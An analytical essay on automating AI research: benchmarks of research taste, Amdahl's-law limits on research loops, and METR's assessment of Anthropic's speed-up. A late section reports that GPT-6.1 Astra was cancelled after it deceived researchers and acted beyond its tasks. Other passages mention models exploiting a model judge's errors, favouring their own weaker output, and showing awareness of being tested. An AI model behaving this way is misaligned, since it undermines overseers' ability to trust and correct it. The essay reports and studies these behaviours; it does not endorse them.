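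Access to the code may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the two methods also used different reviewers and instructions. The inspection is better evidence because it checked reported numbers against the results files. The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at telling accepted human-written ICLR papers from rejected ones, giving them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34 respectively. Given how widely those scores varied, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

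Agents can do some of this checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the code. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents reran researchers' original code and found that one paper stated a setting its released code doesn't use, which a reviewer with only the manuscript could not have noticed. But these audits check whether a paper describes the work accurately, and accurately described work can still be unimportant.

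Automatic reviewers disagree about overall quality. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed the same five agent-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. For one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions, while Muse recommended rejection in one review and major revisions in the other.

People can make some of the judgments in advance. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote success criteria for 15 open problems, and an automated grader checks each submission against those criteria. This works as long as the scientists can foresee what a good answer looks like.

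### Choosing between proposals

Researchers often call this kind of judgment "research taste". The term covers at least three skills: judging proposals, coming up with them, and designing experiments for a given problem. An agent may be good at one and bad at another.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

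The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the one a researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matches the labels 60% of the time, and the other models do so about half the time. Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did far worse on the 18 pairs that shared a question. This was partly because it gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions had said not to focus on that.

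A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually, or six minutes per proposal, plus an hour for discussion. *TASTE* may therefore measure first impressions better than judgments formed after close study.

### Proposing a direction

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents come up with the ideas that people go on to pursue. They gave agents the literature in four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and looked for matches with papers from 2026. They compared several parts of each idea, including its problem, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to the parts that rarely match.

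Six small or open-weight models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. On average, the proposals matched human ideas only 18% as well as human papers matched each other. They addressed the same problems as human papers much more often than they took the same approaches. For example, some large models run slowly because parts of the model have to be fetched from slow memory. One human paper retrained the model to reuse recently fetched parts, while one agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next.

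A proposal that matches no published paper could still be good. Eleven reviewers therefore rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success. Proposals that matched a paper averaged 54, and those that matched none averaged 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas, not missed opportunities.

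Across models, however, matching human papers was a poor guide to quality. The table shows each model's match rate, averaged over the four fields, when agents could read each other's earlier proposals. The ratings come from the reviewers.

| Source | Share of human ideas matched | Overall rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers, compared with each other | 12.3% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
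| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Models with higher match rates almost always have lower ratings from reviewers. Each rating rests on only about 16 proposals, but a research loop that used the match rate as its target would have chosen the model that reviewers liked least. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human ideas come from projects that had already been carried out, and ideas that fail are less likely to become papers. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, measured quality by how quickly a paper gains citations, but says that this proxy is probably flawed too.

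### Designing the next experiment

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight machine-learning problems. Those problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one, in which the researcher picks 500 million training tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is a small model's loss on clean text in those languages.

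The person or model taking the test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, for up to 40 hours of GPU time. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed}}$$

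Both figures refer to the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached that score in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. The model refused to attempt one of the eight problems.

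*TasteVal* can use a well-defined target because its designers have already decided which problem is worth working on and what counts as progress. The agents in the shadow evaluation made these choices badly. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so a bad idea uses some GPU time and then shows up in the score.

To see how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the problems and described the goal only in general terms. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Both models usually built their own test sets. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test questions from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

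Even with a score, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a gain was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. The test also provides little evidence about invention. A model that classified 540 of the models' submissions and all of the experts' found no entirely new component in any of them.

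### Epoch's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

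On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Such a model could discard the better version if a research loop let it decide what to keep. Hiding who wrote each version may not prevent this, because a model that overlooks the main finding when it writes a report may also fail to notice it in another report.

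### How much do experts agree?

All of these tests except *TasteVal* rely on expert opinion at some point, and experts often disagree. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

Disagreement limits how well even a perfect judge can score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

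$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

A perfect judge would match one researcher's label with probability *q*, so the agreement rate gives an estimate of the highest score anyone could reliably reach.

| Labels | Agreement between researchers | Expected score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

A benchmark built on the first set of labels could hardly distinguish a perfect judge from a poor one. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by keeping only judgments that a researcher still felt strongly about after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The final benchmark therefore contains only clear cases, but a laboratory choosing among its best ideas will mostly face close ones.

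Peer review has a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the real reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

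By the same figures, a paper that one committee rejects has about a one-in-six chance of being accepted by another. A developer who submitted six such papers would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one accepted. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an agent does good research, unless the developer reports how many papers it submitted.

More judges can help when disagreement comes from mistakes. Some of the researchers in *TASTE* had misread a proposal, which discussion could correct. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal 62% of the time, a majority vote of about 25 would be right 90% of the time. At six minutes per proposal, having all 25 read both proposals would take five hours of expert time. But some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work at all, and a larger panel can only show which view is more common, so somebody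 has to run the experiment to find out who is right.

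## Which research can run at software speed?

An experiment can take minutes or months to settle a disagreement between researchers, depending on what it measures. Agents write code and start experiments much faster than people do, but they can't make the people who vote on model outputs read faster or a large model finish training sooner. The time an agent saves therefore depends on how much of each research cycle was taken up by the work it now does.

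Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out the same limit for computers in 1967. By what engineers now call Amdahl's law, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

### Two loops and one fast agent

Suppose a person takes an hour to edit some training code and an agent takes one minute. In a loss loop, a five-minute training run then scores each edit, as in *autoresearch*. In a preference loop, each edit requires an hour of training, and then people vote on the model's answers for three days.

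| Minutes per cycle | Loss loop, person | Loss loop, agent | Preference loop, person | Preference loop, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Training | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Voting | 0 | 0 | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| Total | 65 | 6 | 4,440 | 4,381 |
| Speed-up from the agent | | 10.8× | | 1.01× |

Even an agent that edited instantly could make the loss loop only 13 times faster. In the preference loop, collecting the votes in one day instead of three would save far more time than the agent does, making the loop 2.8 times faster. Using both the agent and a model judge that takes one minute would cut the preference loop to 62 minutes, about 72 times faster than the original. This speedup makes it very tempting to use a model judge despite its biases.

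The same reasoning applies to a whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. If coding used to take half the time on each project and the other work still takes as long as before, instant coding would let people finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that coding took more than half the time, AI also sped up the other work, or each project now gets more code.

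In a note on these figures, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses several economic models, which all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a METR survey (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

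### Delay and throughput

The 1.01 figure assumes that the agent waits for each result before starting the next experiment. If it instead started a new one every hour, about 73 experiments would be in progress at any time, and 24 results would arrive each day. Each result would still take three days, but the number of results per day would be about 73 times higher. A person who spends an hour on each edit could prepare only eight experiments in a working day.

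The supply of voters would soon limit throughput. Confirming a ten-point arena lead takes about 9,500 decisive votes, so 24 such comparisons a day would need about 228,000 votes.

Delay still matters when each experiment builds on the last. A preference loop that waits for every result completes about 120 cycles a year, while the loss loop completes about 88,000. A team could test 100 changes to an assistant's tone at once and merge the winners, but two winning changes might work badly together, and testing the combination would take another three days.

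Speeding up researchers also differs from adding more of them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for help as useful as having everyone work faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. Quadrupling the staff would let a company pursue more projects at once, but it would not make a project whose steps depend on one another finish four times as fast.

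### When a crisp target is slow

Validation loss is quick to measure only when the model is small. Training a large model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for 29 days if each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is roughly 800 million times the GPU time of one *autoresearch* experiment.

It would be clear which of two models of this size had the lower loss, but an agent that saved an hour of editing would shorten the cycle by only about 0.1%. Running experiments in parallel wouldn't help much either, because ten of them would need a million GPUs. Laboratories therefore have to base most of their decisions on experiments with smaller models and accept the risk that the results don't hold for larger ones.

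Even small experiments compete for computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

In this model, ten times as much labor with the same compute would make progress about 3.5 times faster, and ten times as much of both would make it ten times faster. Unlike Amdahl's law, the model sets no ceiling on the speedup from extra labor. The lack of a ceiling is plausible if researchers with more help can choose experiments better or find ways to run them with less compute. It is less plausible for a single cycle that has to include a month-long training run.

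### Nine research directions

The table combines these limits with the earlier evidence on how well each kind of score works. The last column is a judgment that researchers in each area might dispute.

| Research direction | What a loop can score | What slows it down | Can it run at software speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels (low-level code for the chips) | Running time, with a check that the output is correct | Very little: a test can take seconds | Yes |
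| Optimizers | Loss after a fixed amount of training | Confirming gains on larger models | Yes, on small models |
| Architectures | Loss and training speed | Retuning the settings for each design, then larger models | Mostly, on small models |
| Data selection | Small models' benchmark scores, because loss is less reliable when the data changes | Noisy scores, then larger models | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Share of answers that pass a program's check | Building tasks without loopholes | Yes, once the tasks exist |
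| Long-task reliability | How often a task lasting hours ends correctly | The length of the tasks and the number of attempts needed | Partly |
| Assistant character | Votes or a model judge's verdicts | Deciding what good character is, then asking people | Only against a model judge |
| Honesty | Benchmarks and staged conversations | Finding out how the model behaves outside tests | Only for the scored part |
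| Conceptual alignment | Nothing reliable | Expert argument, which may not end in agreement | No |

Kernel optimization comes closest to running at software speed. On an Anthropic test in which the model rewrites a program to make it run faster, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

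Reliability on long tasks can be slow to improve even when the score is clear. Suppose a task takes an agent eight hours and a change to its training cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%. By the same formula as for benchmark questions, detecting that improvement takes about 2,300 attempts with each version, or nearly 37,000 agent-hours in total. With enough computers, all the attempts could run at once, but the result would still take eight hours.

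Faster voting would remove only part of the delay in research on assistant character, because a developer still has to decide what kind of assistant it wants. After that, the loop can run quickly against a model judge until the model being trained starts exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### Does verifier's law hold?

Jason Wei's 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a rule that would predict much of this table. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei argues that fast, clear scores let a model take many training steps and learn a lot from each one.

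Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so this record is little evidence of how AI does on hard-to-verify tasks.

The top and bottom of the table fit the law well, but the middle fits less well. The NanoGPT speedrun has a fast, clear and continuous score, yet the best agent in METR's test made the code only about 1.5% faster. Perhaps people had already found most of the possible improvements. That would be consistent with Wei's condition that the task must be solvable. But this condition also makes the second part of the law hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task isn't solvable yet.

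On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.6 Sol closed more of the gap to the official models on creative writing, which has no answer key, than on competition maths, which has one. This result is evidence against the first part. But competition maths is probably harder for such small models, in which case ease of checking is one influence among several.

The law also doesn't cover whether the score measures the right thing. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Wei points out that a system can safely overfit to this problem because it is the only one anyone wants solved. The same is nearly true of a kernel, since the agent tests the same code that people will use. But a new optimizer tested on a small model still has to work on a large one, and a model that passes an honesty benchmark still has to be honest with its users. In those cases, the law is a better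 guide to which scores will rise than to which problems AI will solve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most detailed public attempt to measure whether a leading laboratory's research has sped up. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

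Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous. The numbers behind its conclusion also vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
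| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 1.1-to-2.9 range comes mostly from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A capability index has no natural scale, so more benchmark results alone may not narrow the range much. METR suggests that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

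METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

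In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how that could be consistent with progress only doubling in speed. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth has not sped up, so doubling the overall pace would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding those methods, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the figure to about ten.

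Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate depends on that simple model, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording. Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure, arguing that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this incentive reduces AI's share to less than half.

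Outsiders can't determine whether slow steps limit research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said were confidential and could accelerate other developers. METR says it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check that finding.

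METR thought that Anthropic also understated the speed-up in public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

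All of these figures concern well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The assessment is therefore good evidence that research with fairly clear targets has sped up, but weak evidence about research with ambiguous ones.

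### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model planned for October, because in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which launched earlier that month, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

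The evaluation's result, not its running time, stopped the release. Faster tests would have revealed the problem sooner, but OpenAI would still have needed a better model.

Cancelling a model's release doesn't necessarily slow research, because staff may still be able to use the model to help build the next one. METR therefore dated Anthropic's unreleased models by when most employees got access to them.

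Restrictions inside the company have a more direct effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it, which can slow the research itself.

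### Does ambiguity slow progress?

One view is that ambiguous targets hardly slow AI progress, because lower loss improves most abilities at once and researchers don't need a separate score for each skill. Anthropic adds that breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart, that most progress between them comes from incremental work, and that Claude already does this work well. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people would handle only a single-digit percentage of the work.

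If people kept 5% of the work and the rest became instant, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 20 times. But this counts only the work people do, and a month-long training run takes a month however little of that work it needs. Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains on downstream evaluations at the same pretraining loss, so someone still has to build and check the tasks that models train on.

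The opposing worry is that effort goes to whatever a program can score, so capability improves faster than good behavior and safety. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that people can verify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

How a laboratory divides its compute between capabilities and safety would be useful evidence. METR planned to check this at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

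For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten people with outstanding forecasting records estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on day-long scored research tasks. If AI beat human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the forecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change. These medians are only suggestive because there were so few participants.

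Both views allow capability to rise quickly, but they differ on whether behavior improves with it. In Anthropic's comparison of four models, the stronger ones behaved better in an automated audit, though the strongest was also the most aware of being tested. GPT-6.1 Astra was apparently more capable than its predecessor but failed its alignment tests. Agents have outscored researchers on some alignment problems, so part of safety research may speed up too.

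How far safety research falls behind capability research depends largely on whether developers wait for it. Suppose capability research runs at twice its old pace, while safety questions that need human judgment take as long as before. If developers don't wait for answers, each calendar year brings two years' worth of capability progress and one year's worth of progress on those questions. If they refuse to train or use a stronger model until they have the answers, capability can advance only as fast as people can answer the questions.
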